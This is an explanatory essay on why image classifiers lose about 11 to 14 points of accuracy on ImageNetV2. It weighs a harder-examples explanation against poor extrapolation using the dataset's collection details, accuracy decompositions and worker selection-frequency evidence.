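# Do accuracy drops on re-collected ImageNet test sets come from harder examples or from poor extrapolation?

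## How the new test set was made and how far accuracy fell

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns the name of what it shows, chosen from a fixed list of classes such as "African elephant" or "mud turtle". The program, usually called a model, contains many adjustable numbers. A training procedure changes these numbers until the model gives the right names for a large collection of labelled photographs, the training set. A model could do well on those photographs by memorising them, so researchers judge it on a test set of labelled photographs that were not used in training. The usual score is top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which the model's highest-ranked class matches the label. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the label is among the model's five highest-ranked classes.

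Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected a new ImageNet test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Every classifier they tested was less accurate on the new set than on the original, most by 11 to 14 percentage points. This could be because the new set contains more photographs of a kind the models were already getting wrong, or because the models cope badly with photographs that differ even slightly from those they trained on. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing in some detail how both test sets were made.

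### Building ImageNet

ImageNet's makers took their classes from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms and arranges the sets from general to specific. By August 2014, ImageNet held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 classes, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). The yearly competition described there used 1,000 classes, chosen so that none contains another. In 2012 a neural network trained by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton beat all other entries by a wide margin, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), and that year's data became the standard version of the benchmark. It has 1.2 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images.

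The ImageNet team collected the images in two steps. They first entered the synonyms for each class into image search engines, and widened the queries where they needed more pictures, for instance by translating them into other languages. Almost all the validation images came from Flickr, a photo-hosting site. Because search results are noisy, the team then had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, select the candidates that belonged to each class. The team kept an image if enough workers agreed, and the number required varied by class.

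The organisers never published the labels of the 100,000 test images, and they limited how often a team could submit predictions. The 50,000 validation images had public labels and no such limit, so most papers report accuracy on them, and developers also use them to compare variants of a model during development. The validation set has in practice served as ImageNet's test set, and Recht and colleagues treated it as the original test set and tried to reproduce it.

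### Repeating the recipe

The researchers went back to Flickr and searched for the same WordNet synonyms. They chose photographs from the year directly after the original collection, 11 July 2012 to 11 July 2013, and allowed a second year for classes that ran short. Photographs from the original collection period would have matched ImageNet best in time, but the good ones might already have been used, and near-copies of ImageNet pictures might have slipped in unnoticed. The researchers sorted the results by upload date rather than by Flickr's "relevance" score, because that score may depend on a model trained on ImageNet and so might have favoured pictures that such models already recognise. The searches produced 208,145 candidates.

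Mechanical Turk workers then judged the candidates in a format close to the original. Each task showed the definition of one class, a link to a Wikipedia page and a grid of 48 images. Workers had to select every image with at least one object of that class, even if the scene was cluttered or the object partly hidden, and to leave out drawings and paintings. At least ten workers saw each image. An image's selection frequency is the share of those workers who selected it, so an image selected by seven out of ten has a frequency of 0.7.

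Recht and colleagues could not reuse the original cut-offs because the ImageNet team had not published them, and nobody in 2018 could have rehired the worker population of 2010 to 2012 anyway. Instead, they hid old images among the new. Every grid contained at least six images from the original test set, three from the class in question and three from a neighbouring class. The same workers therefore rated old and new images side by side, which gave the old images selection frequencies too.

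These frequencies vary considerably between classes. They tend to lie between 0.8 and 1.0 for "African elephant" but are much lower for "nail" (the fastener), because workers often confused the class with fingernails. An overall average would have hidden such differences, so the researchers sorted each class's original images that workers had rated into five bins by selection frequency, then drew ten new images in the same proportions. The resulting 10,000 images had an average selection frequency of 0.73, compared with 0.71 for the original test set. This matched version is the main form of the new test set, ImageNetV2. The researchers also built two other versions from images that workers selected more often, and models scored higher on those.

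The researchers then compared every image with a sample of original images from its class, removed wrong, blurry or duplicate ones, and drew replacements. They repeated this until the set stopped changing, after 33 rounds. In one round, about half the pictures for "great white shark" were of museum models or statues, which are less common in the original set, so they removed some. Choices like these are subjective, but they did not create the drop. The researchers ran no models on the images until the set was final, and when they later scored a standard network on the successive revisions, its accuracy had risen by about 4 points over the course of the review.

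The same group had run a similar test a year earlier on CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark of 60,000 pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes. Those pictures were drawn from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures sorted by keyword, many of them still unused. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) traced every CIFAR-10 picture back to its keyword and chose about 2,000 new pictures with the same mix of keywords. They needed to match the mix because the most common keyword in the airplane class, for example, is "stealth bomber", so a new set full of airliners would have been a different test. Accuracy on the new set, now called CIFAR-10.1, was 4 to 10 percentage points lower, and 3 to 15 points lower for the wider range of models in the 2019 paper. Because the old and new pictures came from the same collection, later upload dates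 are very unlikely to explain this drop.

### The size of the drop

For ImageNet, the researchers tested 67 models that span about a decade of work. All but three are convolutional networks, the kind of neural network that has dominated image classification since 2012. The other three use an older method, Fisher vectors, which summarise hand-designed features of an image. A few rows of their results follow.

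| Model | Original test set (top-1, %) | ImageNetV2 (top-1, %) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large), the best model | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 12.3 |
| AlexNet, the 2012 winner | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |
| Best Fisher vector model | 35.1 | 24.1 | 11.0 |

In the full results, the convolutional networks' accuracy fell by 10.3 to 13.6 points. The best model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%. The competition winners had top-5 accuracies of 89% in 2013 and 93% in 2014, which is why Recht and colleagues compare the loss to about five years of progress.

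The order of the models barely changed. No model moved by more than five places out of 67, and the reshuffling at the very top means nothing, because the four leading networks all landed within 0.1 point of one another on the new set. One can in fact predict a network's new accuracy quite well from its old one with a straight line:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11 \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 20.2$$

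with both accuracies in percent. A model at 80% on the original test set should reach 68.6% on ImageNetV2, a drop of 11.4 points, and a model at 70% should reach 57.5%, a drop of 12.5. The slope is the interesting number here. It is greater than 1, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.07 to 1.19, so each point gained on the old images went along with slightly more than a point on the new ones. On CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.69. The line is not perfect at the low end (for AlexNet it gives 42.5%, and the true figure is 44.0%), and the fit improves if one first puts both accuracies on a probit scale, a transformation that stretches values near 0 and 100%.

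### Luck, overuse, or different images

A drop like this could come about in several ways, and Recht and colleagues start by splitting it into parts. Let $L$ stand for a model's error, the share of images it gets wrong. Write $S$ for the original test set and $S'$ for the new one. Each is a finite sample from some much larger population of images that the collection process could have produced; call these populations $\mathcal{D}$ and $\mathcal{D}'$. Then

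$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_{\mathcal{D}}) + (L_{\mathcal{D}} - L_{\mathcal{D}'}) + (L_{\mathcal{D}'} - L_{S'})$$

This is true by arithmetic, since the middle terms cancel. (For ResNet-152 the left side is 21.7% minus 33.0%, or −11.3 points.) What makes the split useful is that each bracket has its own cause. The difference $L_S - L_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the adaptivity gap: the original test set may flatter a model because developers used that very set to choose it. The difference $L_{\mathcal{D}} - L_{\mathcal{D}'}$ is the distribution gap, which comes from any systematic difference between the two sources of images. And $L_{\mathcal{D}'} - L_{S'}$ is a sampling gap, the luck of the draw in picking these particular 10,000 new images. (In the paper its name is "generalization gap".)

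Chance variation is far too small to explain the drop. For a model with about 67% accuracy, the standard error on 10,000 images is $\sqrt{0.67 \times 0.33 / 10{,}000}$, or just under half a percentage point. A 95% confidence interval therefore extends about 1 point to either side; for ResNet-152 it runs from 66.1% to 67.9%. Even at a confidence level of 99.99%, the margin is no more than 2 points. The drop is 11 points, and it recurs in model after model.

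Overuse of the test set was the more serious possible cause. If developers try many variants of a model and keep whichever does best on the same 50,000 images, part of the winner's lead will be real and part will be a lucky match with those images that does not carry over to new ones. This is called adaptive overfitting. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) restates the standard results on how large it can be. If someone fixes $k$ models in advance and tests them on $n$ images, the worst error among the $k$ accuracy estimates is on the order of $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$. If someone instead uses earlier scores to build the next model, a simple strategy can inflate accuracy by as much as $\sqrt{k/n}$. With 1,000 models and 50,000 images, the first formula gives about 1 percentage point and the second about 14, ignoring constants. In theory, then, years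 of competition on one test set could account for the entire drop.

The pattern across models counts against overfitting to the original test set. Later models came from more rounds of selection on the same images, so if overfitting explained the drop, their scores should contain more luck and they should lose more on new images. Instead, they lost less. PNASNet leads AlexNet by 26.4 percentage points on the original test set and by 28.2 points on ImageNetV2, so all of that progress carried over to images that no developer had tuned for. Later models also lost less on CIFAR-10, which is a stricter test because experiments on it take little compute and it has probably seen more tuning.

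Recht and colleagues point out that this argument rules out overfitting that grows from model to model, but not the possibility that any use of the test set causes roughly the same accuracy drop in every model. Such a uniform drop would neither change the ranking nor lower the slope. Testing for it would require a second set from the original collection, kept unused for years, and as far as they know none exists for ImageNet or CIFAR-10.

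Still, overuse of the original test set seems unlikely to have caused an equal loss for every model. AlexNet won the competition in 2012, the year the data came out, which left little time for overuse, yet it lost 12.5 points. The best Fisher vector model, which the researchers reimplemented for their study, lost 11.0 points. The researchers also ran a cross-validation experiment. They set aside five batches of 50,000 images from ImageNet's training data and trained a ResNet-50 network five times, each time holding out one batch and training on the others together with the original test set. If overuse had inflated this network's accuracy on the original test set, it should have done worse on the held-out batches. Its top-5 accuracy on them was between 92.55% and 92.62%, against 92.5% on the original test set and 84.7% on ImageNetV2. The check is imperfect, because developers also tune their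 methods to fit the training images well, and those images come from several search engines, not only Flickr. But these limitations seem unlikely to have concealed a loss of 8 points.

Work on other benchmarks fits with this. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* examined more than one hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. In these competitions, entrants see their standing on one test set throughout, and a separate test set, used only once, decides the final ranking. When both sets come from the same pool of data, comparing scores on the two would reveal a drop even if all entrants shared it.

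There are several partial explanations for why reusing a test set does so little harm. Mania and colleagues measured how similar ImageNet models are by computing, for each of 2,145 pairs, the share of images that both models got right or both got wrong. The average was 0.85, compared with the 0.62 expected if models with these accuracies made mistakes independently. Choosing the higher-scoring of two models can exploit luck only on images where one is right and the other wrong, and there are few such images here. Even without accounting for similarity, the standard bound allows 257,397 models of typical accuracy, fixed in advance, to be tested with at most a 5% chance that any score is off by more than 1 point. Accounting for similarity raises that number about fourfold. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt add, in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, that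 having many classes also limits the bias, and ImageNet has a thousand. These mathematical results depend on certain conditions, so they help explain the lack of overfitting, but the proof of it has to come from the replications.

Moritz Hardt, a co-author of both of these papers, discusses the worry that researchers overfit to benchmarks over time in his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025). In an essay announcing the book, published under the same title by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he argues more generally that model rankings carry over between datasets to a surprising degree, while accuracy figures do not, even between similar datasets. His most striking example is ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images designed to resemble ImageNet only in size. When researchers trained the main ImageNet-era architectures on it from scratch,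 the architectures ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. The ranking of models also held on ImageNetV2, even though accuracy fell.

Luck is excluded and overuse is unlikely, so most of the drop must come from the distribution gap. Recht and colleagues reach the same conclusion and suspect small differences in how people selected the images. They note that their process may have picked harder kinds of image more often than the original one did, which they count as part of this gap. The gap would also include photographs that differ in kind from the old ones and that models get wrong for that reason. In their abstract, they attribute the drop to the models' "inability to generalize to slightly 'harder' images", which covers both cases. Both would produce the same 11-point drop, and the three-part split can't separate them.

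## What the two explanations claim and what each predicts

According to the harder-examples explanation, ImageNetV2 has a larger share of difficult images than the original test set, but a model is equally accurate on old and new images of the same difficulty. According to the extrapolation explanation, the model does worse on new images than on old images of the same difficulty, because the new ones differ in kind from its training images. Both are claims about the distribution gap, and both could be partly true.

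### Splitting the drop in two

Let $d$ stand for a level of difficulty. Write $p_1(d)$ for the share of the original test set at that level and $a_1(d)$ for a model's accuracy on those images, and write $p_2(d)$ and $a_2(d)$ for the same quantities on ImageNetV2. The model's overall accuracy on each set is an average over levels:

$$A_1 = \sum_d p_1(d)\,a_1(d), \qquad A_2 = \sum_d p_2(d)\,a_2(d)$$

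Now take the mixed quantity $\sum_d p_1(d)\,a_2(d)$. This is the accuracy the model would have on the new images if they came in the old proportions of easy and hard. Subtracting it from $A_1$ and adding it back gives

$$A_1 - A_2 = \underbrace{\sum_d \big(p_1(d) - p_2(d)\big)\,a_2(d)}_{\text{harder-examples part}} + \underbrace{\sum_d p_1(d)\,\big(a_1(d) - a_2(d)\big)}_{\text{extrapolation part}}$$

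The harder-examples part of the accuracy drop is zero if the two test sets have the same mix of difficulty, and the extrapolation part is zero if the model does equally well on old and new images at every level of difficulty.

In an invented example with two levels of difficulty, a model scores 90% on easy images and 40% on hard ones. Hard images make up 28% of the original test set, so the model's accuracy there is 0.72 × 90% + 0.28 × 40%, or 76%. The other rows show three new test sets on which the same model scores 64%.

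| Invented test set | Share of hard images | Accuracy on easy images | Accuracy on hard images | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28% | 90% | 40% | 76% |
| New, with more hard images | 52% | 90% | 40% | 64% |
| New, with the old mix but lower accuracy on both kinds | 28% | 78% | 28% | 64% |
| New, with some of each change | 40% | 84% | 34% | 64% |

The fall in accuracy from 76% to 64% is not enough to tell which of these happened. When the share of hard examples rises to 52%, harder examples account for all 12 points. When the shares stay the same and the model loses 12 points on both kinds of example, poor extrapolation accounts for all 12. In the last row, each accounts for 6 points.

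If only the mix of easy and hard images changes, the drop in accuracy equals the increase in the share of hard images (24 points) times the difference in accuracy between easy and hard images (50 points). The harder-examples explanation therefore works only if models were already much worse on hard images, because changing the mix couldn't lower the accuracy of a model that scored the same on both kinds.

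The choice to weight the losses within levels by the old shares is arbitrary. With the new shares, the harder-examples part becomes $\sum_d (p_1 - p_2)\,a_1$ and the extrapolation part $\sum_d p_2\,(a_1 - a_2)$. Both weightings give the same split if the model loses the same number of points at every level. But suppose that 40% of the new images are hard, and that the model still scores 90% on easy images but only 25% on hard ones. Its overall accuracy is again 64%. With the old shares, the harder-examples part is 7.8 points and the extrapolation part is 4.2; with the new shares, each is 6. The 1.8 points that move between them exist only because there are more hard images *and* the model has got worse at them, so there is no uniquely right way to assign them.

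Using the old shares is easier in practice, because it requires the model's accuracy at each level only on the new images. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, split the ImageNetV2 drop this way, with selection frequency as the measure of difficulty. The mixed quantity is then the selection-adjusted accuracy, which is the accuracy a model would have on ImageNetV2 if the selection frequencies of its images were distributed as in the original test set. They call the harder-examples part the "selection gap" and estimate that it is the larger part of the drop. They call the rest the "bias-corrected accuracy gap" and note that it would also include any adaptive overfitting to the original test set. The remainder may therefore not be entirely a failure to extrapolate, although the evidence suggests that such overfitting is small.

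### Measuring difficulty without the models

The formula holds for any definition of difficulty, including useless ones. Suppose "hard" means that the model gets the image wrong. Accuracy on easy images is then 100% on both test sets, and accuracy on hard images is 0% on both. The difference $a_1(d) - a_2(d)$ is zero at both levels, so the extrapolation part is zero. If a model trained only on daylight photographs failed on photographs taken at night, the formula would still attribute the entire drop to a larger share of hard images. Under this definition, the harder-examples explanation is true by definition, so it doesn't help identify why accuracy fell.

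Taking the ratings from a different model is not much of an improvement. Mania and colleagues found that ImageNet models tend to get the same images right and wrong, so a second network trained on the same daylight photographs would probably struggle with the night ones too. This matters when comparing ImageNet with ObjectNet, a test set of household objects that people photographed in their own homes. In *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023) found that ObjectNet was much harder than ImageNet by measures that rely on a model, such as how late in training it learns to classify an image correctly, but that people needed about the same viewing time to recognise objects in either. The lower accuracy of models on ObjectNet would therefore look like the effect of harder images if difficulty were measured with a model, but mostly like poor extrapolation if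 it were measured with people.

Difficulty therefore has to be measured by something other than the models under test, which in practice means people. Worker agreement is the obvious measure, because selection frequencies exist for images from both test sets. A low frequency usually means that the image is confusing or its label is doubtful. But workers have an easier task than the models, because they only decide whether an image contains an object of a named class, while a model has to pick one class out of 1,000. If a photograph labelled "mouse" shows a desk with a computer mouse, a keyboard and a monitor, nearly every worker looking for a mouse will select it, but a model that answers "monitor" will be marked wrong.

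*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports that models do significantly worse on images with several objects when only the ImageNet label counts as correct. For nearly a third of these images, the label does not name the object that human annotators would most likely pick as the main one. If ImageNetV2 had more such images than the original test set, accuracy could fall without any change in worker agreement. Similar classes cause a related problem, since a worker who can't tell two dog breeds apart may select both. Agreement measured from ten workers is also noisy. For an image that 70% of all workers would select, the standard error is about 14 percentage points.

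Expert accuracy measures people on a task closer to the one the models perform. A person studies the 1,000 classes and then names the class of each image without being told what to look for. This is slow, so experts can cover only a fraction of the images, and one expert's answer is either right or wrong. Such data are therefore better suited to comparing two whole test sets than to sorting individual images by difficulty. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) relies on such a comparison. It argues that because people score similarly on the original test set and ImageNetV2, an ideal robust classifier should also show no substantial gap between them.

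That is a reasonable standard for an ideal classifier, but it does not explain why existing classifiers fall short. People have seen far more of the world than ImageNet's training photographs show, so they may easily recognize an object in an odd pose that is hard for any model trained only on those photographs. If odd poses make up 5% of the old images and 15% of the new ones (invented figures), models will lose accuracy solely because the mix changed, while the experts may find the new images no harder.

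Mayo and colleagues used viewing time, which gives finer grades of difficulty. Participants saw a photograph for one of six durations, from 17 milliseconds to 10 seconds, followed by a patterned mask that disrupted further processing, and then chose among 50 class names. An image's minimum viewing time is the shortest duration at which at least half the participants get it right. The researchers collected 200,382 judgements on 4,771 images, with seven people per image at each duration. Images that took longer to recognise tended to be poorly lit or to show untypical or partly hidden objects, which fits the ordinary meaning of "hard" fairly well.

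Still, the design leaves out some of what makes ImageNet difficult. The researchers cropped each photograph around the object, which removes most of the clutter, and chose 50 household classes that look as different from one another as possible. The results would therefore hardly reflect the difficulty of crowded scenes or of similar classes such as dog breeds. The images came from ImageNet and ObjectNet, so the results don't allow a direct comparison with ImageNetV2.

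All three measures can overstate the role of extrapolation, because whatever difficulty they miss can end up in the extrapolation part. Suppose, as an extreme case, that worker agreement were unrelated to what makes images hard for models. In the invented example with more hard images, every level of agreement would then contain 28% hard images in the old set and 52% in the new one. The model's accuracy would fall from 76% to 64% at every level, and the formula would assign all 12 points to extrapolation, although only the mix of images had changed. Real measures are better than that, but the extrapolation part is still best treated as a remainder, which may contain a failure to extrapolate along with other things.

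Recht and colleagues' summary of their result uses the language of both explanations: "inability to generalize" suggests poor extrapolation, and "harder" suggests a change in the mix of images. By "harder" they seem to mean harder for models. On CIFAR-10, they found that people did about as well on the new images that were hardest for models as on the original ones, and concluded that these images were harder only for the trained models. If "harder" means only that, the summary restates the drop without explaining it.

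The paper's argument that most of the drop is a distribution gap doesn't support the extrapolation explanation over the harder-examples one, because it defines that gap to include more frequent sampling of harder kinds of image. The paper's suggestions for what might make the images difficult, which include object size, unusual poses and filters such as sepia, don't support it either. The original set presumably has plenty of small objects, so a few more of them would be a change in the mix. Sepia photographs might be so rare in the training data that a model has never really learned to handle them, in which case the problem would be extrapolation.

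### Changed images, changed labels and the need for overlap

Statisticians usually divide differences between datasets into two types. In covariate shift, the inputs change, but any given input would still get the same label. In the second type, the label for a given input changes. More hard images and new kinds of image would both be covariate shifts, so this division does not separate the two explanations. The second type does suggest another possible cause, that the new set might label the same sort of photograph differently.

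*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) argues that the usual accuracy drop comes largely from scoring each image against a single label. Across 315 networks, top-1 accuracy was roughly 6 to 14 points lower on ImageNetV2, and the difference narrowed noticeably, but did not disappear, when any valid label counted as correct. This result could reflect a change in the inputs, if the new set has more photographs with several objects, or a change in the labels, if it has the same number of these photographs but its makers tended to name a different object in them.

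Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, developed a method for estimating how much of a loss comes from changed inputs and how much from changed labels. Let $R_1(x)$ be a model's expected error on input $x$ under the labelling of the first dataset, and $R_2(x)$ the same under the labelling of the second. The method introduces a shared distribution $S$, which gives the most weight to inputs that are common in both datasets. Writing $E_1$, $E_2$ and $E_S$ for averages over the first dataset, the second and the shared distribution, the increase in error is

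$$E_2[R_2] - E_1[R_1] = \underbrace{E_S[R_1] - E_1[R_1]}_{\text{familiar but harder inputs}} + \underbrace{E_S[R_2 - R_1]}_{\text{changed labels}} + \underbrace{E_2[R_2] - E_S[R_2]}_{\text{rare or unseen inputs}}$$

If $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the densities of the two datasets at $x$, the shared distribution is proportional to $p(x)q(x)/(p(x)+q(x))$, which is large only where both are large. Nobody can write down these densities for photographs, so the researchers train a second classifier to guess which dataset an input came from. They then weight each input by the estimated probability that it came from the other dataset, so inputs that clearly belong to one dataset count for little.

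They tried this on census data with shifts they had set up themselves, so they knew what the answer should be. One model, trained on West Virginia data to predict whether a person has a job, scored 70% there but 61% in Maryland. The researchers had withheld people's education, which differs between the two states, so two people with the same recorded details could have different chances of having a job. The method correctly attributed most of the loss, 6.3 points, to the changed relation between inputs and labels. When they added education, a newly trained model reached 70% in Maryland.

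Another model was trained only on people aged 25 or under and then tested on all ages. The method attributed 17.2 points of the drop to rare or unseen inputs and almost nothing to the other two parts. In a milder version, the training data included all ages but overrepresented young people. The method then attributed 2.0 points to familiar but harder inputs and 5.2 to rare or unseen ones.

This milder case is the problematic one for ImageNetV2. The model had seen only a few older people, and most of its loss was still attributed to rare or unseen inputs. That could reflect either a larger share of hard cases or a failure to extrapolate. Cai and colleagues warn that the allocation between the two parts that concern inputs may not mean much, and they suggest treating the two as similar in practice. That is sensible advice for someone who wants to repair a model. But the boundary between those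 two parts is also roughly the boundary between the harder-examples and extrapolation explanations, so looking at the inputs alone will not sharply separate the explanations.

The method can use a separate measure of difficulty, because any description $z$ of the data can replace $x$. If $z$ is the level of difficulty, the two parts that concerned inputs now capture changes in the mix of difficulty, and the middle part compares old and new images of equal difficulty. If the original test set's mix is also used as the shared distribution, the formula reduces to the two-part split above. The middle part is then the extrapolation part, and it includes the effects of everything that can differ between images at the same level, including changed labels and difficulty that the measure missed.

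A test on satellite photographs shows how much the explanation for an accuracy drop depends on how the inputs are described. A standard network lost about 7 points of accuracy on later images, and nearly all of the loss came from changes in the inputs, as described by the network's own internal features. A second network, trained to produce similar features for earlier and later images, also lost about 7 points, but 5.3 of them fell under a changed relation between features and labels. The training had hidden the difference between the inputs, which moved most of the loss to another part of the formula without reducing the total.

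All these comparisons need the two datasets to overlap, because one can't compare accuracy on old and new images at a level of difficulty where one set has no images. Cai and colleagues state that their decomposition is invalid without overlap. This is little problem for worker agreement, since ImageNetV2 follows the original distribution at least approximately. Whether the datasets also overlap in the kinds of image they contain is part of the dispute.

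Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, call a shift in-support if every input from the new distribution could reasonably have come from the old one, and out-of-support if some could not. For example, a model might learn to tell cats from dogs on photographs in which 90% of the cats are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors. A test set with mostly outdoor cats is an in-support shift, because the training data had some outdoor cats. A test set of night photographs is out-of-support if all the training photographs were taken during the day.

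Poor extrapolation can't cause a purely in-support drop. The model in the outdoor-cat example may still do badly because it has learned to rely on the background. The two-part split counts this as a case of harder examples, since outdoor cats were already difficult for the model and there are now more of them. But crowd workers wouldn't find an outdoor cat hard to recognise, so if we measured difficulty by human performance, we would wrongly attribute the drop to extrapolation.

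### Predictions for each kind of evidence

No single measurement settles the question, so it helps to know what each explanation predicts. Some predictions concern effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on the new test set minus the accuracy expected from its score on the original test set, based on the trend among standard models. Cohen-Wang and colleagues argue that pre-training, in which a model first learns from another large dataset, helps with extrapolation but not with failures on familiar kinds of input. If they are right, pre-trained models should show effective robustness on ImageNetV2 only if poor extrapolation causes much of the drop.

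Human accuracy is a weak test of the two explanations, because images can be harder for models in ways that people don't notice. Both explanations predict that model accuracy rises with worker agreement, so the relevant test is whether a gap remains between the original and re-collected test sets at equal agreement.

| Evidence | If the new set has more hard images | If models extrapolate poorly |
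|---|---|---|
| Test sets chosen by a stricter rule for worker agreement | Accuracy returns to its original level once the mix of difficulty is the same | Accuracy stays below its original level at equal agreement |
| New measurements of worker agreement | Agreement is lower on the new images, and correcting for this removes most of the drop | Agreement is about equal, or correcting for it leaves most of the drop |
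| Accuracies of many models on both sets | Models lie close to one line, whatever data they learned from | Models with the same training data may share a line, but models with broader data rise above it |
| Human accuracy | People also do worse on the new images, unless the difficulty is peculiar to models | People do about as well on the new images as on the old |
| Resemblance between old and new images | The new images are of familiar kinds in different proportions | Some new images are of kinds that the training data lack, and the extra errors concentrate there |
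| Broader training data or pre-training | Accuracy rises on both sets, with little effective robustness | Effective robustness rises clearly |

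## What happens when images are chosen by a stricter rule

ImageNetV2 is one of three test sets that Recht and colleagues drew from the same pool of Flickr candidates. The three differ in how strongly workers had to agree that an image showed its class, and models scored very differently on them. This experiment is the main evidence for the researchers' view that the new images are harder.

They tried several rules because they could not reconstruct the original one. The doctoral thesis of Jia Deng, one of ImageNet's creators, describes how the team computed a cut-off for each class but omits details such as the binning procedure and the number of images used. Each of the three new rules selects ten images from each of the 1,000 classes, so the mix of classes is always the same.

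The main version of ImageNetV2 used a rule called MatchedFrequency, which matched each class's new images to its original ones by selection frequency, using five bins that were each 0.2 wide. For example, if 40% of a class's rated original images had frequencies between 0.6 and 0.8, four of its ten new images were chosen at random from candidates in that range. When a bin ran out of candidates, the researchers used the next bin up. This affected only 0.8% of the images and made the set slightly easier.

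For Threshold0.7, the researchers ignored the original distribution and drew ten images per class at random from the candidates that at least 70% of workers had selected. TopImages is stricter and contains the ten candidates with the highest selection frequency in each class. The Flickr searches returned about 208 candidates per class on average, so these ten are roughly the top 5%.

The researchers reviewed all three sets by hand to remove incorrect images, then ran the same models on each. The accuracy changes below are averages over the models, relative to the original test set.

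| Test set | Mean selection frequency | Change in top-1 accuracy (points) | Change in top-5 accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.71 | – | – |
| MatchedFrequency | 0.73 | −11.8 | −8.2 |
| Threshold0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 | −1.2 |
| TopImages | 0.93 | +2.1 | +1.8 |

Top-1 accuracy differs by about 14 points between MatchedFrequency and TopImages. That is as large as the spread among the study's convolutional networks, which range from 69.0% to 82.9% on the original test set, excluding AlexNet and the SqueezeNet models, which their designers tuned to match AlexNet. Top-5 accuracy varies more with the selection rule than with the network, spanning 10 points across the three test sets and about 8 across the networks.

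| Model | Original (top-1, %) | MatchedFrequency | Threshold0.7 | TopImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9 | 72.2 | 80.2 | 83.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 75.3 | 80.3 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 71.4 | 76.6 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 51.3 | 58.2 |
| Best Fisher vector model | 35.1 | 24.1 | 29.1 | 34.2 |

Every convolutional network scored higher on TopImages than on the original test set. The Fisher vector models came within a point of their original accuracy but did not reach it. PNASNet, the best model on the original test set, scored lower on MatchedFrequency than VGG-19 did on TopImages.

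### From the three test sets to a cause

The argument rests on the premises that images are harder for models when fewer workers select them, and that models regain their original accuracy, and slightly more, when tested only on the images with the highest agreement among workers. The photographs in all three sets come from the same website, and the same workers rated them under the same instructions, so the 14-point spread must come mostly from the selection rule. Recht and colleagues infer that small differences in how people filtered the old and new images could have caused the original drop.

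Such differences could have arisen in many ways. The workers had changed, and pay or the exact task format can also affect how carefully people choose. The new web page showed the images in more detail, but it took up more than one screen, so workers had to scroll.

The experiment shows that filtering can change accuracy by enough to explain the drop, but it does not establish that filtering caused it. The recovery on TopImages is weaker evidence than it looks. In the earlier invented example of poor extrapolation, the model scored 76% on the original set and lost 12 points on new images, both easy and hard. On a new test set of only easy images, it would score 78% and appear to have recovered completely, even though it scores 90% on easy images from the original set.

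TopImages could hide a loss in the same way, because its images have much higher agreement than the original ones.

### The average of 0.71

In the paper's measurements, workers selected images from the original test set 71% of the time on average, the lowest rate of the four sets. The rate for MatchedFrequency was 73%, yet models lost 12 points of accuracy on it. If images that workers select less often are harder, MatchedFrequency should have been very slightly easier than the original.

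Threshold0.7 fits the harder-examples explanation even less well. Its mean selection frequency was 14 percentage points higher than the original test set's, yet models still did 3.2 points worse on it. From Threshold0.7 to TopImages, mean selection frequency rises by 0.08 and top-1 accuracy by 5.3 points. By rough linear interpolation between the two, new images would need a mean selection frequency of about 0.90 to be as easy for the models as original images with a mean of 0.71.

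Chance in choosing which original images to rate can't explain this, because the ratings covered at least 20 original images per class, or 20,000 in total, which is plenty for estimating an average. The distributions are also unlikely to differ much despite their similar averages, because MatchedFrequency copies the original share of images in each bin within each class.

The harder-examples part of the drop is then close to zero, because the old and new sets have almost the same measured mix of difficulty. Nearly all of the 12 points fall in the extrapolation part. Taken at face value, the ratings are therefore evidence against the claim that ImageNetV2 has more hard images. Recht and colleagues note that all three new sets have higher selection frequencies than the original, but they do not reconcile this with their argument.

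The size of the drop depends on the same measurement. The researchers made MatchedFrequency their main test set because its average was closest to 0.71. If that figure is wrong, they may have compared the original images with the wrong set of new ones.

### Accuracy at equal agreement

Comparing old and new images with equal agreement can separate the explanations, and an appendix to the paper does this. The researchers sorted both sets of images into the five bins of selection frequency and computed every model's accuracy in each bin.

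The first premise holds up well. On MatchedFrequency, models were about 20 points less accurate on images that 40% to 60% of workers had selected than on the set as a whole. On original images in the same bin, they were about 10 to 15 points less accurate than average. Worker agreement is a useful guide to how difficult an image is for models in both the original and new sets.

At the same measured agreement, models did worse on the new images in every bin, by about 20 points in the middle bins and 5 to 10 points in the lowest and highest. Poor extrapolation would produce this pattern, but harder examples would not if the ratings capture difficulty correctly.

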